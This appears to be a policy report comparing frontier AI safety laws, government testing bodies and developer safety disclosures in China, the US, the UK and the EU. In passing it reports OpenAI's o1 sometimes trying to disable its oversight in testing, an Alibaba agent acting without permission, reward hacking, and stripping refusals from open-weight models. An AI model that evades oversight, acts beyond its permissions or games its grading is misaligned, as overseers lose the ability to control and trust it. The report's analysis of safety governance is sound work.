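California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

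Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers often use their most capable systems internally for months before release. The law protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 lets each company choose the tests and thresholds in its safety framework, so California has little to enforce if the framework commits the company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawmakers increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold developers to account, and examines what the frameworks commit companies to do.

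New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could tell the public whether a company ran the tests its framework describes, which outsiders can seldom learn from the company's own report.

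Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and issued an order against state AI laws that December. The December order directs federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court, but it cannot repeal them. A few states therefore do most of the regulating of frontier developers in the United States, and Congress could take away their power to do so by passing a weaker national law.

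| | China (binding rules) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Generative AI services for the public; filing for those that could influence opinion | General-purpose models; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
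| Severe risks named | None in the filing standard's list of 31 risks | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation (in the code) | CBRN, autonomous crime and cyberattacks, loss of control | Catastrophic risks, much as in California |
| Testing | Content tests before launch | Evaluations of systemic risk, including attacks on the model | As the company's framework specifies | As the company's framework specifies |
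| Publication | Filing number; labels on output | Summary of training data; the model report goes to the AI Office | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework |
| Incident reports | Usually within four hours, for serious network incidents | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
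| Penalty | Suspension; fines of up to 10 million yuan for the gravest violations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The American fines are small for the companies they apply to. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. China's maximum fine is about the same size, but CAC can also take a product off the market.

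### One release in three places

Suppose a Chinese company earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants to release a chatbot to the public in Shanghai, Paris and San Francisco on the same day. Its own testers have found that the model gives a biology graduate substantial help in growing a dangerous virus.

In Shanghai, the company cannot launch the chatbot until CAC has accepted its filing. The company runs the content tests, submits its keywords and questions, and labels the chatbot's output. The filing standard does not cover viruses, so officials may never learn of the finding unless the company tells them or their own testers think to ask the chatbot about viruses. If they do find out, they can delay the filing indefinitely.

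In Paris, the company needs no approval. It should have notified the Commission when training crossed the threshold, possibly months earlier. It must assess and reduce the biological risk, for instance by filtering the training data or blocking dangerous requests. If it has signed the code, it must also explain in its report to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can investigate later, fine the company up to $60 million (3% of its turnover) and have the model withdrawn.

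In San Francisco, the company publishes its framework and a summary of its assessment, so the public may hear about the virus there first. The company can then release the model if it has followed its framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model with this ability and the company releases it anyway, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state has a much weaker case without such a limit in the framework.

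A company that releases only a model's weights, without a chatbot, may have nothing to file under China's 2023 measures, because they apply to services for the public. Yet anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards. California counts making a model available for others to use or modify as deployment. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they pose a systemic risk. The widest gap in Chinese law is therefore in open-weight releases, the type for which Chinese developers are best known. Export controls on models might close part of this gap, but only for downloads abroad.

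### Do the rules mainly protect political order?

Critics of Chinese AI policy argue that "safety" rules are content control under another name. The filing standard is good evidence for this view. Its first group of risks, violations of core socialist values, has eight items, including inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security, damaging the national image, and promoting separatism. The 2024 edition recommended at least 200 blocked keywords for each item in this group and at least 100 for each type of discrimination, but set no minimum for the remaining risks, such as breaches of privacy.

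The models' behaviour fits this emphasis. In tests cited by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, leading Chinese models refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi, evaded them or repeated official positions. The duty to file also depends on whether a service could influence public opinion. A laboratory can therefore run a model internally without telling CAC, even if it is far more dangerous than a weak chatbot that has to go through the whole procedure because it has a large audience.

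But the political group accounts for only eight of the 31 risks, and it includes terrorism and obscenity, which most governments restrict. Nine risks deal with discrimination, five with commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, seven with harm to individuals and two with accuracy. Some of these rules, and the ones on companions, do protect Chinese parents and office workers. The critics have a stronger case on severe risks. The 2024 edition had a sentence asking developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these behaviors.

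Defenders of the Chinese system reply that it at least gives the state a way to stop a release, an argument Compliance Week makes in the title of *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly comprehensive system and ask why the United States, which lacks even a basic federal framework, keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety.

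This reply is strong against the United States, where no regulator has a general power to hold back a chatbot until it passes a test. It is weaker against the EU, where the Commission can withdraw a model and the law already requires developers to look for severe risks. CAC has the stronger power before launch, but so far it has used the filing mainly to check content. It publishes a list of the services that pass but doesn't explain why others fail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a model because of a severe risk.

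Chinese officials know that the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, told state television in September 2026 that China still needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components. CAC could make a quick start, without a new law, by adding questions about pathogens and cyberattacks to the filing standard. Judging the answers would be harder than judging political ones, because an official can easily see that a chatbot has insulted the party but needs a biologist to tell whether its instructions for growing a virus would work.

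## The bodies that test AI systems

The CAC can stop a chatbot from launching, but it mostly checks the chatbot's content. A government-backed laboratory in Shanghai and institutes and universities in Beijing employ the Chinese researchers best able to judge whether a model is dangerous. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them can legally demand to see a company's model before its release. British and American testers lack that right too and depend on developers to give them access. The EU's AI Office has been able to compel access since August 2026, but mainly to models already on the market.

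### What testers need from a developer

Anyone can test a public chatbot by asking it questions and grading the answers. But if it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether the model can't answer or has only been trained not to. This matters because a determined user may find a way around a refusal. To find out, the tester needs a version of the model without its safety training. Paul Triolo, in his report with Graylin and colleagues, lists other things that outsiders rarely get: copies of the model saved during training, records of its internal calculations, and details of the systems that train and run it.

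Chinese testers can get some of this access without permission, because so many Chinese models are open-weight. Once DeepSeek or Moonshot AI publishes a model, a laboratory can download it, remove its refusals and test what information it can provide, but by then so can everyone else. Access before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, even though they are the easiest to examine afterward.

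### CnAISDA, the counterpart for foreigners

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the Chinese response. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not explain which risks they meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute before the government had announced one.

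Meanwhile, the foreign institutes formed an international network. Its ten founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024 without China, although a few Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations then circulating for China's absence. Chinese agencies may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

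CnAISDA debuted three months later at the Paris summit. Its eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and CCID, a research and services body under the industry ministry. CCID had done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suspect it was included to provide administrative support or represent industry. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a member, although its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Institute of Automation and had shown the UN a slide naming such a network months before the summit.

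Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA had government support but did not name the agency that gave it. Singer and colleagues guessed it was the state planning agency, which now seems more likely because the official who confirmed the support at WAIC in 2025 came from that agency.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers asked whether CnAISDA was a serious national commitment or mostly talk. There was good evidence that it was mostly talk. The association had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. The document it presented in Paris also differs between the two languages. In English, governments and scientists should "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In Chinese, the recommendation is only for early warnings about such systems. Testers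 can check a model against a threshold, so the English version is a stronger commitment.

However, the founders chose to talk about catastrophic risks when other countries were losing interest in them. France and India had announced institutes weeks earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. China's decision to use a network is only weak evidence of insincerity, since Canada and France did the same.

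Since then, CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. It organised the safety plenary at WAIC in 2025, gave its name to the industry's updated safety commitments, and hosted the closed session on critical infrastructure in 2026. According to Tsinghua University, participants at that session were still discussing the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutes. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, confirms that the network itself does not test models.

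AI Frontiers had suggested that taking on work inside China, such as evaluations, would be stronger evidence of CnAISDA's commitment. There is no public record of it doing so. Calling it a "front" is still too harsh, because several members test models and would presumably continue if the association closed. CnAISDA is useful as a point of contact for foreigners who want to reach them, but a new meeting does not in itself increase China's capacity to test AI systems.

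### The Chinese testers

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably CnAISDA's most capable member at testing AI systems. Its OpenCompass platform collects hundreds of benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for models that process text and images. Researchers use it to compare open and proprietary models across generations. Most such benchmarks measure how well a model performs, so a high score gives little information about how dangerous the model is.

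The laboratory studies danger in a separate research programme, named after Zhou Bowen's 45° law. The programme covers robots, AI used in science, and interpretability. The laboratory ran its 2025 tests of frontier risks with Inspect, software written by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). British and Chinese researchers can therefore compare at least some of their methods without an agreement between their governments.

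CAICT runs the most regular programme. Jeffrey Ding compared three Chinese evaluations in 2025 and called CAICT's "the clear standout" for its frequent updates. Companies choose whether to take part. As ChinAI describes the first round of 2026, CAICT announced the tests and invited companies to register. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests fell into five groups:

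- models, including the safety of those that write code
- platforms on which companies develop large models
- products, such as AI smartphones
- the use of AI to improve security, including automated tests with agents
- infrastructure, including a measure of how far AI can write code on its own

A company could earn a certificate for its smartphone without anyone checking whether its best model can help to make a weapon.

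CAICT has begun to fill this gap, at least in its plans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the second version of CAICT's safety benchmark, from February 2026. The first version covered harmful content, attacks on a model's safeguards, and safety in applications. The new one adds agents, sectors such as energy and finance, and frontier risks: self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this list, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the rest. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because CAICT's 2024 plan was also broader than the results it published in 2025, which covered only coding models and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

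CAICT also leaves model names out of most of its published results. A hospital can learn that some Chinese models are risky, but usually not whether it is using one of them. Anonymity probably leads more companies to register, since a bad result does them little harm, but it also removes much of the pressure to fix the problem.

Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the government has started another benchmark project, which addresses data leaks and hallucinations. These failures are common and important, but a model could avoid both and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

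TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026 to write standards that testers can use. Zhou Bowen chairs the group, and his four deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The committee's priorities for the year were closer to everyday regulation. They included grading the risks of AI applications and measuring how well organisations manage safety, as well as AI companions, agents, guardrails and data protection.

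More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). These standards could matter more than CAICT's certificates if CAC uses them to judge filings, as it does with the current standard.

In Beijing, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international standards for evaluation, and Andrew Yao's team, also at Tsinghua, is developing safety benchmarks and ways to automate testing. Zeng Yi's institute has its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, which includes catastrophic and existential risks. The institute has also published a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through China in early 2026.

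### The British, American and European bodies

UK AISI comes closest to being a template for the other bodies. It belongs to the science and technology ministry, and it started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. It tests models for abilities such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack, and researches how developers could show that a system is safe. It cannot force a company to hand over a model, but developers have given it early access. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

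That American counterpart, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations.

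The pause came as the government was implementing a new executive order. Under the order, national security agencies work with the center on a secret test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Participation is voluntary. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

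By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which describes it as "tiny". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Some of the center's work still reaches the public through partners, such as DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry that the company Scale published in October (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In June a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

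The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, though only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require the provider to give access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses access. These powers apply to models on the European market, so the office has little authority over a system that a developer uses only internally.

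| Body | Main task | Power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad | None | None known | Some members build models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds and tests models | None known | Its own; no known right to others | Competes with companies whose models it tests |
| CAICT | Runs voluntary assessments | None known | Only what companies submit | Belongs to the industry ministry and works closely with companies |
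| TC260 working group | Writes standards | Indirect, if CAC uses a standard in filings | None known | Its chairman runs a laboratory that builds models |
| UK AISI | Tests models and does research | None | Voluntary | Belongs to a ministry that also promotes the AI industry |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Tests for national security risks | None | Voluntary, through agreements | Staff report informally to the White House |
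| EU AI Office | Enforces the duties for general-purpose models | Can demand documents and access; the Commission can fine | Limited | The Commission also promotes European AI |

An organisation chart shows who may demand a model, who employs the testers and whom they report to. Readers need published tests to judge whether the testers are competent, and a delayed or cancelled release to see whether anyone acts on their findings. On paper, the American center has better access to frontier models than CAICT, but the public probably learned more from CAICT in the second half of 2026.

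### One institute or a network

Triolo thinks the Chinese government is deliberately building a network in which laboratories, universities, standards bodies and evaluators each contribute something different, so foreigners who kept asking for China's AI safety institute were asking the wrong question. The government has organised semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology in a similar way, with overlapping institutions instead of one independent agency. He also sees a division of labour between two cities, with Shanghai building the infrastructure for testing frontier models and Beijing working out which risks to test for, why, and how the results should fit into national and international rules.

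Triolo's geographic division of the work is only roughly right. CAICT, which runs the most regular tests, is in Beijing, and so is Yao's team, which runs automated evaluations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI that defines red and yellow lines, which is the kind of conceptual work Triolo assigns to Beijing. Several Chinese groups seem to be doing both conceptual work and testing, each in its own way.

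Under this arrangement, two groups that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes. The government also avoids having to choose a winner among powerful institutions, which Singer and colleagues consider one reason for CnAISDA's design. A network is also harder to silence. The White House could halt most of the American center's publications with one instruction, whereas a Chinese official would have to contact several ministries, two city governments and a number of universities to do the same. This protection is modest, since a party order would reach all of them.

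The main drawback is that nobody has to act. The Asia Society's briefing calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries, where the people who understand frontier models lack power and those in power don't understand the models well enough. For example, if an unreleased Chinese model could break into a power grid's control systems, CAC would see the chatbot before launch but would mainly check its answers for banned content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could find the problem but might have to wait until the company published the model. CAICT could also find it, if the company registered and that year's tests happened to cover cyberattacks.

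Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised the UN, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that Chinese law does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. Zhang said the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Triolo has seen little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. He also points out that the laboratory is a developer, a state-backed research institute and a commercial operation, as well as a potential judge of its competitors. Building models gives its researchers skills that outside testers struggle to acquire, but Alibaba has good reason not to show an unreleased model to a competitor.

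Britain and the United States have private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that do not sell models. Concordia AI is perhaps the closest Chinese equivalent, but it also helps write the standards and works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Secret testing is harder to compare. Since April 2024 the American nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Asia Society's briefing finds no sign that Chinese testers have similar links with biosecurity experts or the police. But foreigners might well not know about such links, and two of the deputies in TC260's working group come from bodies that could provide them.

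The briefing's preferred solution is for talks between Washington and Beijing to push China to give a few of CnAISDA's members real authority. This seems optimistic when American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers. UK AISI, by contrast, has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. The academy would be an awkward partner for Americans because Washington placed it on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

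At WAIC in 2026, several people told Alvin Wang Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. The agency's inspectors can visit declared nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements to let them in. Inspectors of AI models would need a similar right of access, which China, Britain and the United States have not yet given to their own testers.

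## What AI companies promise and disclose

None of China's testing bodies can legally demand a model before its release, so outsiders learn about a developer's safety work mostly from the developer. Most large Chinese developers have signed at least one safety pledge, but they publish much less than the leading American companies do about how they test for severe risks or what results would make them hold back a model.

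### The Chinese commitments

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) that December. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT is its secretariat. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI did not sign. CAICT and its partners presented an updated version at WAIC in July 2025, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reprinted it in Chinese and English.

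| Subject | Promise in December 2024 | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Put someone in charge of safety, set "risk baselines" and manage risks throughout a model's life, including when releasing it openly | None of substance |
| Testing | Attack each model before release or update to find its faults; test large models in fields such as health care, finance and law | None of substance |
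| Data | Look for poisoned training data; encrypt users' data and limit access to it | None of substance |
| Infrastructure | Run regular penetration tests; prepare for incidents | None of substance |
| Transparency | Disclose safety practices and each model's abilities, limits and risks | None of substance |
| Frontier research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; publish the findings | Agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements" removed; misuse in high-risk settings added |
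| International cooperation | No promise | Share experience and good practice; teach the public about AI |

The sixth commitment changed most. Concordia AI noted that the drafters had removed agents and robots. They also cut the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the first version's closest reference to loss of control. The cut was odd for a session where Geoffrey Hinton was one of the main guests. The alliance covers agents in a separate set of commitments, which 13 Chinese companies had signed before the rise of OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI.

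The Chinese preamble says that self-discipline is key to winning "the trust of society" (社会信任), where the English version says "the trust of the international community". The drafters evidently had foreign readers in mind.

Five more companies joined in 2025, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is a leading developer of frontier models. AI Frontiers counted DeepSeek as absent from this second round, but according to Concordia AI, CAICT's website adds the five newcomers to the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

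Outsiders have little evidence of whether the companies keep their promises. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and its website summarises 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these "relatively generic", with few details about any individual company. CAICT also promised to check the commitments through disclosure and testing.

That same July, CAICT rated the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, all signatories to the commitments. ChinAI reports that two models were rated high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The commitments require testing but set no pass mark, so a high-risk rating does not show that a company broke its promise.

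The pledge could still become the basis for binding rules. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) notes that the same alliance drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020. Chinese regulators later built on that work in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The Seoul commitments and Western frameworks

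The Chinese drafters probably modelled their text on the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies had signed seven months earlier. The organisers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts, especially on red-teaming, safety teams and transparency. The Chinese companies promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The Chinese signatories have to set a "risk baseline", but have not promised to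 publish it or to hold back a model that fails to meet it. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have found red lines too restrictive, because it wanted AI to boost the economy and was still dealing with the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A framework usually starts with a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer chooses tests to show whether a model is close to having this ability, lists the safeguards the model would then need, and names the people who decide whether to release it.

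By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (Zhipu) and the French company Mistral had not. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, so they were more than a year late. AI Frontiers had found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The closest Chinese equivalent is the framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, but it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

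Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Few of the thresholds in Western frameworks are numerical. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Critics can still identify what Anthropic has weakened by comparing its new framework with the old one, but they have no comparable document from DeepSeek.

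### What six Chinese developers disclose

Z.ai is the most open of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and the only one that answered the institute's survey. Reviewers credited it with some capacity to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. The index also reported that Z.ai had let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and was working on a plan for existential risk.

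Alibaba divides safety work between its Qwen model team and a company-wide security team. The reviewers found the company more transparent than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and thought it had properly handled a case in which an agent acted without permission. The 2026 edition lists recommendations for DeepSeek but no progress.

Some newer disclosures deal with specific dangers. Concordia AI reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and that DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its developers grade it. These are practical measures against real problems, but a company can take them without disclosing what it would do if its next model could help develop a biological weapon.

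The index does not cover Moonshot or MiniMax, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the strongest Chinese models. MiniMax signed both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments, while Moonshot is on neither list of signatories.

ByteDance made the most visible change on 13 October 2026, when its AI research unit, Seed, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) reports that Seed moved its Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team into the department. The department will write rules for how models should behave, test and train models for safety, and build safeguards and monitoring. Its priorities include agent safety and preventing CBRN misuse. *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the department is recruiting ten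 researchers worldwide.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes the unit as the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Alibaba and Z.ai already had safety teams, so the unit is new mainly in its rank and its place inside the laboratory. Until then, 杨 explains, most Chinese developers had treated safety and alignment as part of company-wide compliance. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can influence it much earlier than a compliance office that sees the finished product.

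It is unclear how much power the department has. 郑's *字节Seed单设安全部门* notes that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release decisions, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. The department's power affects many people, since ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had 382 million active users in June.

Two months earlier, ByteDance reportedly set up another department with "safety" in its description. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for the company's models. This work matters for model quality, but the department is not a second team for severe risks.

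### A Chinese model report beside an American system card

Developers usually publish a document with each important model. American companies call theirs a system card and devote much of it to safety, while Chinese companies tend to publish a technical report about how they built the model. The difference is clear in the documents for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Both models are old now, but they are useful to compare because they came out less than two months apart and competed directly.

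| Item | OpenAI's system card for o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek's first report on R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | General description | Detailed account, including failed attempts |
| Harmful content | Results of tests on refusals and jailbreaks | Short description of safety training, no test results |
| CBRN misuse | Tested and rated "medium" risk | Not covered |
| Cyberattacks and autonomy | Tested and rated "low" risk | Not covered |
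| Deception | Tested; the model sometimes tried to disable its oversight | Not covered |
| Outside testers | Apollo Research, METR and others | None named |
| Rule for release | No release above "medium" risk after safeguards | None |
| Model weights | Secret | Free to download |

Singer cites two of OpenAI's more worrying results, the "medium" rating for weapons and the attempts to switch off an oversight mechanism, which occurred in 5% of cases in one test. By publishing these results, OpenAI gave its critics evidence against its own product. DeepSeek's report does mention that safety training lowered R1's score on a Chinese quiz of factual knowledge, because R1 had learned to refuse some of the questions.

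But DeepSeek was far more open about how it had built R1, and anyone could download the model and run the missing tests, though only after its release. Outsiders could test o1 only on OpenAI's terms.

DeepSeek later disclosed some of the missing safety information. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, and it included results from safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests. DeepSeek judged R1's safety to be moderate, roughly on a par with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

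American disclosures also have large gaps. In the 2026 index, OpenAI had the broadest set of tests, but outsiders examined its models only after a period of wide internal use. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, researchers give two groups of people the same dangerous task and let only one group use the AI, to see how much it helps.

### The AI Safety Index

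The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sorted it into six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

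| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
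| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies scored lower than in the previous edition. DeepSeek's score fell the most, from 1.02 to 0.47. The institute had added two indicators and changed some reviewers, so Alibaba's small drop, from 0.98 to 0.87, may not reflect any change at the company.

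One objection is that the index rewards Western habits of disclosure. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company took part in a voluntary scheme. These include reporting to the G7 (China is not a member), signing the EU's code of practice, and answering the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public documents and that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to the survey. The institute says it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. It also says Chinese companies may make fewer public pledges because they deal with the government through other channels.

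The grades for current harms partly support the objection. Reviewers considered models' performance on safety benchmarks, the harm they had reportedly caused, and matters such as privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. The two Chinese companies also received an F for risk assessment, but that grade depends much more on what they have published.

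The objection does not explain the whole gap. Information sharing was among the better scores for all three Chinese companies, so it did not lower their averages. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also failed. The reviewers were briefed on Chinese regulation and included the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi. The companies probably have not submitted the missing tests to a regulator either, because the CAC's filing standard has no test for biological weapons or loss of control. If Alibaba tests for these dangers, it does so voluntarily and has chosen not to publish enough to earn a passing grade.

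The reviewers have struggled to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the state. In 2025 they praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules required, such as labelling content and reporting incidents, and welcomed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. But in 2026 they described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential risk. Both judgments are reasonable, because obeying a good rule protects people, but China has no binding rule on what developers should do with a model that might escape their control.

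### What laboratory staff say in private

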